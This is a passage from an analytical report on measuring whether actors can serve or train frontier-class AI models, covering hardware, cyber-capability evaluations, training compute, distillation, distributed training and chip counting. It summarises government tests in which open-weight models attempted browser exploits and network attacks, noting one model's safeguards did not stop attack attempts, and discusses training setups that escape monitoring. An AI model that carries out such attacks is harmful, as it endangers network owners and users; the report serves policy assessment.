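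Some models fall between the two sizes. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Flash has 320 billion parameters, according to DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, and would take up 160 gigabytes at 4 bits per parameter. The blogger jyn puts the hardware for running one of Z.ai's "flash" models at $5,000 to $15,000, which a university department or a criminal group could afford.

### What an actor gains by running Kimi K3

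By Moonshot's own figures, Kimi K3 was frontier-class in July 2026 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a test of command-line work. It scored 88.3%, against 88.0% for Claude Fable 5 and 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), by Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, reports a much larger gap in the ability to attack computer systems.

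The institutes used two tests. The first, ExploitBench, has 41 tasks, each built on a known flaw in the part of the Chrome browser that runs websites' code. It scores how far a model gets towards a working exploit. The second is a simulated company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack on it has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. The average ExploitBench score for the US models comes from ThreatCluster's *Scmp Kimi K3 Cyber Capabilities Assessed*, a summary of press coverage.

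| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models |
|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | 76% on average |
| Tasks in which the model could run any code it chose | – | 0 of 41 | 20 of 41 on average |
| Average step reached in the network | 11 of 32 | 17 of 32 | 28.5 of 32 |
| Complete attacks on the network | – | 1 of 10 | 6 and 7 of 10 for the best two |

The institutes had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Ordinary customers get those models with safeguards on, whereas Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. The practical gap for an attacker without special access is therefore smaller than the gap in the table.

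Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, which is weak evidence of how often it would succeed because the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had built in a route for the attacker. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, poorly defended company networks by itself if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. They call the assessment preliminary, partly because how Kimi K3 was hosted limited which tests they could run.

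The July result was out of date within months. On 29 October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 had produced Firefox exploits for roughly $1,000 each, covering six releases of the browser. An actor's capability can therefore rise sharply without new chips, because the same servers can run the next open-weight model.

### Power, engineers and software

A ministry's 96 chips draw less than 0.2 megawatts, which an existing data centre can often supply. The 24,000 chips needed to serve a population draw 31 to 43 megawatts, and a country with an unreliable grid may struggle to supply that continuously. This is one reason to assess each scale of use separately. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that control over inference is within reach of most states, unlike frontier training.

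Running the model takes skilled engineers, but not many. Umans had Kimi K3 online the day its weights came out, with no advance notice and no agreement with Moonshot, and opened the service to all its customers six days later. But Umans was already processing a trillion tokens a week, and a ministry starting from nothing would take much longer.

Good engineers can also greatly reduce the amount of hardware needed. Umans' first set-up, on 16 B200s, could safely handle only two agents at a time. A different set-up on the same chips had enough memory for about 150 sessions of 150,000 tokens each, though at a lower speed per user. On a B300 server, changing one setting cut the longest mid-answer pause from about 22 seconds to 1.26 seconds.

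Software support matters most for actors with older chips or chips from makers other than Nvidia. The H200, like the H100, belongs to Nvidia's Hopper generation. vLLM's *Kimi K3* (2026) recipe lists two H200 servers as a verified set-up, and Nvidia has a recipe for 32 of the chips. But at 107 tokens per second per user, SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 2.8T · Chip comparison* gives 70 tokens per second for each H200 and 11,814 for each GB300, a newer Nvidia chip. That is 169 times as many, a far larger gap than the one between the chips' rated speeds. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* attributes much of the gap to missing software, since nobody had tuned the necessary programs for Hopper. A count in H100-equivalents can therefore greatly overstate what an actor with older chips can do with a new model, at least until someone does that tuning.

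Chips from AMD, Nvidia's main US competitor, could run Kimi K3 from the day it was released. With vLLM, AMD's MI355X processed 1,622 tokens per second in SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for Kimi K3*, about a quarter of the B300's 6,083. With AMD's own software, the MI355X beat even the GB300 on performance per dollar at some speeds. Moonshot also tested Kimi K3 on chips from other vendors, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. For any chip without published results, the assessor should look for a measured speed on the model before counting the chip at its rated speed.

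### Whether developers will keep publishing weights

Everything so far assumes that the actor can get the weights. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking as* (2026) reports that Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Selected security partners had access during that time. Z.ai then published the weights, so its policy had not changed. A future model could be dangerous enough for a developer to withhold it altogether, and China reportedly plans to control exports of models.

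Such restrictions would apply only to new models. Kimi K3 fits on a single two-terabyte hard drive, and Hyperstack downloaded four copies at once in about 32 minutes. Nobody can recall those copies or the many others made since July. An actor that has stored the weights and owns suitable chips can keep using Kimi K3 for as long as the hardware lasts.

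## Checking whether an actor can train a frontier-class model

An actor that does not want to depend on others' weights has to train its own model. The basic check is whether the actor's chips can supply enough compute to train the model in the time available.

### The two formulas

training compute = 6 × active parameters × training tokens

compute available = chips × rated speed × utilisation × time

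Running a model takes about two FLOP per active parameter for each token. Training takes about six, because calculating how to adjust every weight adds about four. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) uses this formula to estimate the training compute of 809 models. Utilisation is the share of the chips' rated speed that they achieve in practice.

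DeepSeek-V3, the Chinese model that DeepSeek used to make its reasoning model R1, has 37 billion active parameters. Epoch AI estimates its training compute at 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which corresponds to about 15 trillion tokens, or 400 per active parameter. This ratio varies a lot between models, and Epoch AI finds that among open-weight models it has grown by a factor of 3.1 a year since 2022. Training compute is therefore hard to estimate from a parameter count alone. If Moonshot AI trained Kimi K3's 104 billion active parameters at the same ratio as DeepSeek-V3, it needed about 42 trillion tokens and 2.6 × 10^25 FLOP.

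Running 1,000 H100s at 40% utilisation for 90 days provides about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, slightly less than training DeepSeek-V3 took. A run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 33,000 H100s for the same period.

Many teams would not reach 40%. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, assume 15% to 35% for pre-training on the H800. That chip has the same rated speed as the H100 but slower memory and connections. At those rates the 1,000 chips would yield only 1.2 to 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning is even less efficient because the chips spend much of their time generating text. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% for it in their main text and 1% to 10% in their appendix, so any estimate of its cost is rough.

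An actor short of chips can train for longer. Longer runs account for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018, according to Epoch AI. But a team usually has to fix its main methods at the start, and better ones appear during the run. With a fixed cluster and a fixed finishing date, the best run length is 1/ln 3 years, or about eleven months, if methods improve threefold a year, and about five months if they improve tenfold.

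### How leading models compare

The table converts Epoch AI's estimates into the number of H100s needed for a 90-day run at 40% utilisation. The last column gives each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI).

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | H100s needed | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | 5 × 10^26 | 167,000 | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 22,000 | 150 |
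| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 7,000 | 126 |
| Qwen3-Max (Alibaba) | September 2025 | 1.5 × 10^25 | 5,000 | 145 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking (Moonshot AI) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 1,400 | 145 |
| DeepSeek-V3, updated version | March 2025 | 3.4 × 10^24 | 1,100 | 137 |

Epoch AI labels its training compute figures for Grok 4, GPT-5 and Qwen3-Max "speculative". When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI sometimes infers a language model's training compute from its benchmark scores. Using such an estimate as evidence of how much compute a given score requires would be circular.

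Even allowing for large errors, the table shows that compute alone does not determine capability. Kimi K2 Thinking scored within two points of OpenAI's o3, which was seven months older, after a training run that 1,400 H100s could complete in three months. Dozens of institutions could assemble that many chips, but very few have published a comparable model, which suggests that the final training run is not the main obstacle.

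All these models date from 2025 or earlier. According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If that continued, a frontier run in December 2026 would take about 6 × 10^26 FLOP, extrapolating from the GPT-5 estimate, or 5 × 10^27, extrapolating from Grok 4. Finishing the run in 90 days would require between 190,000 and 1.6 million H100s. Even the lower figure is far beyond an actor with a few thousand chips.

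### What the final run leaves out

Denain and Wu use rents of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. At those rates, the 90-day run on 1,000 H100s costs $3.2 to $6.5 million, and a run of 10^26 FLOP costs $107 to $214 million.

These figures cover only the run that produces the finished model. Before it, developers test ideas at smaller scales, generate training data, and train models that they never release. Some runs also fail. Denain and Wu compared the cost of final runs with total research spending on compute at three companies:

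| Company | Research compute in about a year | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% |

At these shares, the total compute bill is four to ten times the cost of the final run. The 10^26 FLOP model would need roughly $0.5 to $2 billion of research compute. Some of that spending goes toward ideas that benefit later models, so not all of it should be counted as the cost of this one.

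A follower should need fewer experiments than a pioneer because it can copy what works. MiniMax's higher share fits this expectation, but Z.ai's does not. MiniMax's figure also depends heavily on a rough estimate for its Hailuo video models, and without them its share falls to about 12%. Three companies are too few to show whether followers need fewer experiments, and an assessor should not assume that a newcomer can skip them.

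Salaries and data add to the cost. Early-career researchers earn about $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic and $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic also spend billions on data, including practice tasks for reinforcement learning. The leading companies' annual budgets are far larger. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* puts Anthropic's computing and infrastructure costs at almost $10 billion for July to September 2026, including serving customers as well as research.

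### How falling requirements change the answer

An actor that falls short today may succeed later with the same chips, because better algorithms and data reduce the compute needed for a given capability. The waiting time is:

years = log(shortfall) ÷ log(annual reduction factor)

If the requirement falls threefold a year, a 33-fold shortfall closes in about 3.2 years. This time depends heavily on the rate of decline, and published estimates of that rate differ enormously.

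The threefold rate comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study of how well 231 models predicted text. Its estimated halving time is eight months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. *The Price of Progress* found about the same rate from the falling prices of open models, after removing the effect of cheaper hardware.

Studies based on benchmark scores tend to give higher rates. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) has a central estimate of sixfold a year, rising to ninefold for the models with the best methods. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* looks at the least compute any model has yet used to reach each score. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviews this literature and gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50.

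The lowest estimates of the rate of algorithmic progress come from experiments. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates 2.1-fold a year. Gundlach's follow-up, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates 1.6-fold a year when data and model size stay the same.

| Estimate | Annual reduction | Time to close a 33-fold shortfall |
|---|---|---|
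| Gundlach, fixed data and size | 1.6× | 7.4 years |
| Gundlach and colleagues | 2.1× | 4.7 years |
| Epoch AI, 2024 study | 2.8× | 3.4 years |
| *The Price of Progress* | 3× | 3.2 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | 6× | 2.0 years |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10× | 1.5 years |
| MIRI | 60× | 10 months |

Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts. Experiments with fixed data leave out improvements in data, which Epoch AI thinks may account for most of the progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If training efficiency improved tenfold a year, it rose about a millionfold between them, which is hard to explain by the modest differences in their design. Training data has changed far more than design has. Developers now filter it heavily, and stronger models wrote some of it.

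The fast rates therefore partly reflect what developers gain from other people's models. An actor that can buy data and train on the outputs of frontier models may progress about tenfold a year. For an isolated actor that relies on published papers, two- to threefold is a safer assumption.

### Whether the gains appear only at large scale

Gundlach and colleagues also question whether small developers benefit from progress as much as large ones. They removed well-known improvements from a small model and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same performance. Most of the improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two, and all of them together reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Adding published estimates for improvements they had not tested still left the total below 100-fold, whereas the 2024 study had implied a 22,000-fold gain in efficiency between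 2012 and 2023.

They then compared the transformer, which nearly all current language models use, with an older network design, the LSTM, at several sizes. The transformer's advantage grew with compute, from 7.9-fold at an easy performance target to 29-fold at a harder one. Extrapolating to 2023 training budgets, they estimated a total gain of 3,360-fold from all improvements. The move to transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data accounted for 88% of that gain on a logarithmic scale. They conclude that developers with little compute have seen much slower progress than those with a lot.

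Their largest experiments used at most 10^18 FLOP, and Epoch AI objects to their extrapolating the results across five orders of magnitude. The experiments also leave out better data and post-training. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the pattern but suggests it may have arisen because companies were building ever larger models, which led researchers to develop methods that suit them. In that case, a field with less compute might have found better methods for small models.

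The dispute matters less than it seems for most countries. Gundlach and colleagues measured slow progress in tiny training runs, of around 10^16 FLOP. A cluster of 1,000 H100s can do hundreds of millions of times more computation, which also exceeds the 2023 budgets to which they extrapolated. Its owner can therefore get the full benefit of the transformer and of the better balance between model size and data. The finding is more worrying for a small laboratory with a handful of chips, and for anyone who expects future methods to work equally well at every scale.

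*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) notes that smaller developers would also catch up more slowly if the leading companies kept their improvements secret. Mertens and colleagues found large differences in efficiency between developers, and even between models from the same company. Within each company, models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, so a newcomer should not expect its first model to be among the efficient ones.

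### Wider access and better performance

Falling requirements also help the leaders. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The access effect lets more actors reach a given level of performance, because reaching it costs less each year. The performance effect gives every actor a better model for the same money, so the best-funded developers still reach new capabilities first.

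The cost of training an image classifier illustrates the access effect. Reaching 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021, partly because chips became cheaper. Pilz and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power a dollar buys doubles about every two years. Combined with methods that improve threefold a year, this would close a 33-fold shortfall in 2.4 years, instead of 3.2 years with better methods alone. Cheaper computing power helps only actors that can buy new chips, which an actor under sanctions may be unable to do.

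An actor can match an older model while falling further behind the frontier in compute. With its 1,000 H100s, it would need 3.2 years to match a model that took 10^26 FLOP to train. If frontier runs keep growing fivefold a year, they will be about 170 times as large by then. The frontier developer, which used 33 times as much compute as the actor at the start, would then use about 5,500 times as much.

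Mertens and colleagues studied models released between late 2022 and early 2025, using scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning in many subjects. Compute explained 80% to 90% of performance at the frontier, where the top model's training compute rose nearly 5,000-fold. The compute that major developers needed to reach a fixed low score fell 50-fold.

Which effect matters more depends on the question behind the assessment. If officials fear one particular capability, such as writing working attacks on a browser, the access effect matters more because it determines when more actors will be able to train a model with that capability. If two armies or trading firms will use their models against each other, a small difference in performance can be decisive, and matching an old model is of little use. On some tasks, though, performance is so close to its ceiling that a leader can gain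 hardly any further advantage. For example, programs have read handwritten digits with more than 99% accuracy since the early 2000s.

### Post-training an open-weight model

An actor with too little compute for pre-training can start from weights that somebody else has published. DeepSeek-R1, for example, was built from DeepSeek-V3. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and that R1 took 4.0 × 10^24 including V3's training, so turning V3 into R1 took about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a fifth of the compute used for V3. A cluster of 1,000 H100s could do that in 35 days at 20% utilisation or 140 days at 5%.

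Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg that moving from conventional to reasoning models was worth as much as a tenfold increase in pre-training compute, although reasoning models cost more to run. A country with 1,000 H100s could therefore plausibly produce a strong reasoning model from a good open-weight base, even if it could not train a comparable base.

Memory becomes a problem with the largest models. Full training with common settings takes about 16 bytes per parameter, because the chips must store each weight at high precision together with the information needed to adjust it. For Kimi K3 that comes to 45 terabytes, which would fill about 560 H100s, compared with the 20 to 32 needed to run the model. Methods that train only a small set of added weights need less memory, but they usually change the model less.

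This route depends on other developers continuing to publish strong models. It also requires a supply of practice tasks that software can mark, and engineers who can keep reinforcement learning stable.

Outsiders can often recognise the resulting model from its documentation or from a network design that matches an earlier model. The training itself is harder to detect, because reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text and would probably look much like ordinary inference from outside a data centre.

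### Distillation

Distillation can take very little compute when a suitable base model already exists. DeepSeek trained several of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models on R1's outputs, and according to Epoch AI, about 4 billion tokens are enough for such a project. For a model with 32 billion parameters, the training formula then gives 7.7 × 10^20 FLOP. One server with eight H100s could supply that in about three days.

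The 32-billion-parameter version scored 72.6% on AIME, a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The 7-billion-parameter version scored 55.5%, and the 1.5-billion-parameter version scored 28.9%.

However, mathematics is a favourable case, and broader tests show smaller savings. Olmo 3, an open model whose developers used distillation as one of several techniques, outperformed the best open models of its size with a sixth of the training tokens. Epoch AI treats this sixfold saving as an upper limit on what distillation contributed. It concludes that a developer can probably come close to a frontier model's general ability with several times less compute, but not ten times less. A fourfold saving would shrink a 33-fold shortfall to about eightfold.

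Most of the evidence about large-scale distillation concerns China. Anthropic attributes about 45 million exchanges with its Claude models to four Chinese companies, according to *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the US think tank SCSP. Alibaba accounts for 28.8 million of them, MiniMax for 13 million, Moonshot AI for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for 150,000. These are allegations by a competitor, and nobody outside Anthropic has verified the counts.

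The effect of that data is also disputed. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* estimates that the exchanges attributed to MiniMax and Moonshot AI contained 150 to 400 billion tokens. That much data could meaningfully improve post-training, since the comparable data set for Olmo 3 had 20 billion tokens. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would have made almost no difference.

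Interconnects and Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, both point out that the best models now owe much of their ability to reinforcement learning, in which a model has to learn from its own attempts. Training on another model's outputs can prepare a model for reinforcement learning but cannot replace it. An actor that uses distillation therefore still needs a base model, its own chips and its own reinforcement learning.

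A US official told Reuters that industrial-scale distillation is the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disagreed and named engineering, algorithms, data and model design as further causes. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in the matter, credits Chinese developers' talent in *2028* (2026) but also stresses distillation and gaps in export controls. SCSP, which is also critical of the Chinese companies, concedes that benchmark scores cannot be used to separate home-grown progress from the effects of distillation.

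*"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) divides Chinese capability into a home-grown part and a part derived from the United States. If distillation contributes a lot, China's measured lag understates how far behind it would be without access to American models. Providers can restrict access, so an assessor should state whether a forecast assumes that access will continue.

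The provider of the stronger model can best detect distillation, because it can see unusual patterns of requests. Others have to rely on documents. A Reuters review, reported in AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), covered more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. In one of the papers, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described using about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 to help train a Qwen model. What a model calls itself is much weaker evidence. Z.ai's GLM-5 often identified itself as Claude, but it could have learned that from AI-written text on the web.

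### Training spread over many sites

In ordinary training, all the chips exchange their results after every step, which requires very fast connections and normally a single site. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo method lets each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes.

An improved version, Streaming DiLoCo, reduces the demands on the network further (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 398*). The sites share one part of the model at a time and continue training while the data travels. They also send the changes at 4 bits per number instead of 32, and the researchers saw no sign that this made the model worse. For a model the size of Kimi K3, a full exchange would shrink from 11.2 terabytes to 1.4 and take about 19 minutes instead of two and a half hours over a connection of 10 gigabits per second.

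The method makes scattered chips usable but does not reduce the compute a model needs. Four universities with 250 H100s each could together supply at most 3 × 10^24 FLOP, the same as a single 1,000-chip cluster. Each site must also hold a full copy of the model in memory, which for Kimi K3 would take about 560 H100s per site. This requirement rules out a network of home computers for the largest models. The method suits an actor that has several medium-sized clusters and engineers who can keep them working together for months.

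Streaming DiLoCo dates from early 2025, so an assessor should look for the largest model trained this way since then. The assessor can calculate that model's training compute from its size and number of training tokens, then compare it with the compute used to train frontier models.

Outsiders would find such a project harder to spot than a single large data centre, because no one site would stand out by its size or power use. Chip purchases would still leave records, and network operators might notice regular heavy traffic between the sites. Falling compute requirements also make detection harder. *The Closing Window* (2026) warns that dangerous models may eventually need so little compute that developers can train them on small clusters that nobody monitors.

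### Common errors

A sensible budget for training a model is several times the cost of the final run, although people often quote the cost of that run as the cost of the model. Under Denain and Wu's assumptions about prices and utilisation, DeepSeek-V3's final run cost between $4 million and $19 million. A ministry that budgeted only that amount for its own model would have no money for experiments, failed runs, data or staff. Z.ai, which like DeepSeek trails the frontier, spent $216 million on research compute in a single year.

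Another mistake is to treat an adapted model as one trained from scratch. Alibaba had already paid for the pre-training behind the 32-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek distilled from R1, and DeepSeek had paid for R1 itself. Leaving out that earlier work would make it seem that eight chips are enough to build a strong reasoning model. Developers in rich countries also adapt foreign models. Hsiao (2026), in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*, reports that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

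Some models don't fit neatly into either category. Thinking Machines, an American company, pre-trained its Inkling model independently but began the fine-tuning with data generated by Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, according to Sequoia's *America's Open-Model Paradox*. Inkling is good evidence that the company can pre-train a model, but weaker evidence that it could have reached the same performance without data from a foreign model. The assessor should therefore record where the starting weights came from and, separately, which other models supplied training data.

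## Counting a country's AI chips from trade, sales and data-centre records

A training run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 33,000 H100s for 90 days, and serving Kimi K3 to 10 million people takes about 24,000 B300s. Almost no government publishes a full count of the AI chips on its territory, so finding out whether a country has that many requires combining several incomplete records.

| Record | What it covers | Main gaps |
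|---|---|---|
| Chip makers' sales, divided among owners | Most AI chips sold worldwide and their largest buyers | Location; owners in most countries |
| Customs records | Hardware that enters or leaves a country | Owners and users; smuggled goods |
| Lists of known clusters | Individual machines, with size and owner | Most of the world's AI compute |
| Satellite images, power and permits | The size and opening date of one site | Chip types, users, space inside shared buildings |

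### Sales divided among owners

Chip makers report revenue to investors but seldom say how many chips they sold. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) estimates the number for Nvidia and AMD by dividing their AI chip revenue by an average price. It puts AMD's AI chip revenue at $1.7 to $2.4 billion in the third quarter of 2025. That would be 57,000 to 96,000 chips if AMD had sold only its new MI355X, at $25,000 to $30,000 each, or 113,000 to 240,000 if it had sold only the older MI300X, at $10,000 to $15,000. AMD does not disclose the mix, so the paper infers it from launch dates, known orders and company statements.

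This method does not work for Amazon, which makes its Trainium chips for its own data centres. Two Amazon campuses, in Indiana and Mississippi, had about 1.3 million Trainium2 chips between them by January 2026. You et al. judged that to be roughly half of all Trainium2 chips, so they estimated a total of 2 to 3 million.

Estimates of 2025 output by Huawei, the main Chinese maker, range from 200,000 chips (US Commerce Department) to about 805,000 (SemiAnalysis). You et al. used about 800,000, which equals 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 450,000 to 620,000. The Commerce Department's figure would give at most 160,000 H100-equivalents, far below that interval. It may cover only chips made entirely inside China, but until someone settles this, an assessor of China should use a wider range than the published one.

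Most of the uncertainty intervals in Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* database extend about 1.5-fold either side of the central estimate. The database counts delivered chips, including some not yet installed, and does not subtract retired ones. Retirements matter little for now because chips sold in the last two years make up most of the total.

Epoch AI then divides the chips among owners, using company disclosures and analysts' estimates. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese companies owned just over 5%, excluding smuggled chips (Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer*, 2026). Apart from Chinese companies, Epoch AI names only large American cloud companies and xAI, so a Brazilian or Norwegian owner is counted in the remainder. The technology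 news site Notebookcheck points out that Nvidia reports revenue by the customer's billing location, so its accounts do not show where the hardware went either.

### Customs records

Customs records are more useful for a middle-sized country because they show where goods arrived, regardless of who paid. Companies package nearly all advanced AI chips in Taiwan, so almost every other country has to import them. Epoch AI's AI Chip Imports database, launched in October 2026, relies on this, as 何 (2026) explains in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距*.

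The assessor begins with product codes. Countries share a system of six-digit codes for traded goods, and many add their own digits. *GPU Market December 2024* (2024) gives 8473.30.1180 as the main ten-digit code for GPUs. Many countries publish only the first six digits, and 847330 covers computer parts in general. A GPU can also cross the border as a bare chip or inside a finished server, and these have different codes. The American Enterprise Institute, a US think tank, warns in *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (2025) that many chips enter a country inside other goods, so they don't appear in its chip imports.

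The next step is to separate AI hardware from everything else under the same trade code, because counting it all greatly overstates the number of AI chips. OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026) uses code 854231, for processors and controllers, as a proxy for AI chips and reports world imports of $304 billion in 2023. At $25,000 per chip, that would be 12 million AI chips in one year, close to the 15 million H100-equivalents that chipmakers had sold in total by January 2026. Most of those imports were ordinary processors for phones, cars and computers.

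Three checks help separate AI hardware from ordinary servers in trade data. The first is average value per unit, since an AI server with eight GPUs costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and an ordinary server perhaps ten thousand. The second is whether trade rose suddenly above its 2022 level, before the AI boom, which also suggests AI hardware. The third is Taiwan's own export records. The assessor has to get these from Taiwan because, as World Trade Atlas notes, a widely used world trade database puts the island under "Other Asia". For the United States, Waugh's *Trade in AI-Related Products* used a language model to sort the country's ten-digit trade codes. Products for building and running AI infrastructure made up 23% of US imports in 2025, but that category is much broader than chips.

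Dividing the remaining value by the price per GPU gives the number of chips. If a server costs $35,000 to $50,000 for each GPU inside it, imports of $1 billion represent 20,000 to 29,000 GPUs. The assessor also needs to know the GPU model, since a B200 is rated at more than twice the speed of an H100.

Some of the hardware a country imports is later exported. Mexico, for example, imports chips and sends finished servers to the United States, so adding both countries' imports would count the same chips twice. The assessor subtracts these re-exports, preferably using the receiving countries' records, because exporters sometimes record far less than importers do.

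Finally, the assessor adds the chips that the country makes for itself. Most countries make none. China's come mainly from Huawei, which Epoch AI expects to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

By this method, 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 went to the United States, about 10% to China (including China's own chips), and about 18% to all other countries together. The US share reached 78% in the first half of 2026, according to 何, so the gap is widening. China has about 18% of the chips but only 10% of the compute, so the average AI chip there has about half the rated speed of the average chip elsewhere.

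China's 10% is consistent with the figure of just over 5% from the ownership data. Customs data cover chips in China, while the ownership data cover chips that Chinese companies own and leave out smuggled ones.

### Lists of known clusters

Researchers also compile lists of individual machines from company announcements, news reports and public rankings. The data set that Pilz and colleagues compiled for *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covered an estimated 10% to 20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in March 2025. Coverage differed between companies, sectors and types of hardware, but they believe the overall distribution is broadly representative.

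That may be true for the United States, which has many machines on the list, but a small country's share can be badly wrong. Suppose a country has 1% of the world's AI compute, all in one national supercomputer, and the list covers 15% of the world's total. The country appears to have 6.7% of the total if the machine is on the list, and nothing if it is missing. Scaling up the country's total to make up for the missing 85% would make the first error worse, because the list already includes all the country's compute.

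In data-centre records, a country whose compute is mostly public will often look stronger than it is, because public research centres tend to announce their machines and private companies often don't. A country that keeps its compute secret will often look weaker than it is. Staff at the US Federal Reserve (2026), who used Epoch AI's cluster data, treat China's figures as a lower bound and left China out of their chart of planned clusters because they had too little information.

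For a small country, such a list is most useful as a minimum count. If the listed machines add up to 5,000 H100-equivalents and are still running, the country has at least that many.

### Evidence from a single site

An assessor can check a large data centre directly. For example, Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* tracks Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, from land clearing in October 2023 to a capacity of 81,000 H100-equivalents and 170 megawatts in August 2026.

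Epoch AI's analysts count a building only when satellite images show it is complete and in use. In March 2026 the campus's Building 4 had cooling towers, but the analysts saw no water vapour above them and a crane still stood over the building, so they left it out. By May, coloured streaks in the images showed the fans were turning, and cars were parked in front. The estimate for the campus then rose from 19,000 to 41,000 H100-equivalents. The analysts gave no AI capacity to the northern part of the campus because it lacks the heavy cooling that AI chips need.

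Official documents can help predict when a data-centre campus will add computing capacity. In September 2026 the local government announced that Building 2 had completed its acceptance filing. Epoch AI allows three months for installing servers, so it expects the campus to reach 104,000 H100-equivalents in late December.

Estimating how many chips a building holds is the weakest step. The size of the cooling equipment indicates how much power the site can use, but the number of chips also depends on their type. An H100 is rated at 700 watts, and a data centre typically draws about twice its chips' rated power, or 1.4 kilowatts per H100. At that rate, 170 megawatts would run about 121,000 H100s. Epoch AI's figure is a third lower because Epoch assumes that the site uses Huawei's Ascend 910B and 910C chips, which perform fewer calculations per watt.

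The estimate also depends on the share of racks in use. Epoch AI assumes 76%, a rate reported for the wider Horinger district. The buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents if every rack were in use, and about 53,000 if half were.

Site evidence works best for large campuses built for one owner. It can miss a few hundred servers in rented space inside an ordinary data centre, which may be most of what a smaller country has. For such countries, grid connection requests, planning permits and procurement notices are likely to be more useful than satellite images.

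### Where H100-equivalents mislead

Epoch AI bases its conversion on rated speed at 8-bit precision, which developers now widely use for inference and the leading companies also use for training. Most chips run twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, so using 16-bit speeds instead would rarely change the result much. The larger problem is that the unit measures only calculation.

Nvidia's H20, which it designed for China to comply with US export limits, is the clearest example.

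| Chip | 8-bit speed (trillion operations per second) | Memory | Memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 80 GB | 3.35 TB per second |
| H20 | 296 | 96 GB | 4.0 TB per second |

One H20 is 0.15 H100-equivalents, so 100,000 of them count as 15,000. That is a fair measure for training, where calculation speed is usually the main limit. When a model answers a single user, however, the main limit is memory speed. By that measure, 100,000 H20s equal about 119,000 H100s, roughly eight times the 15,000 count. The advantage shrinks when a server handles many users at once, because calculation speed becomes the limit again. For inference, an H20 is therefore equivalent to between 0.15 and 1.2 H100s, depending on the workload.

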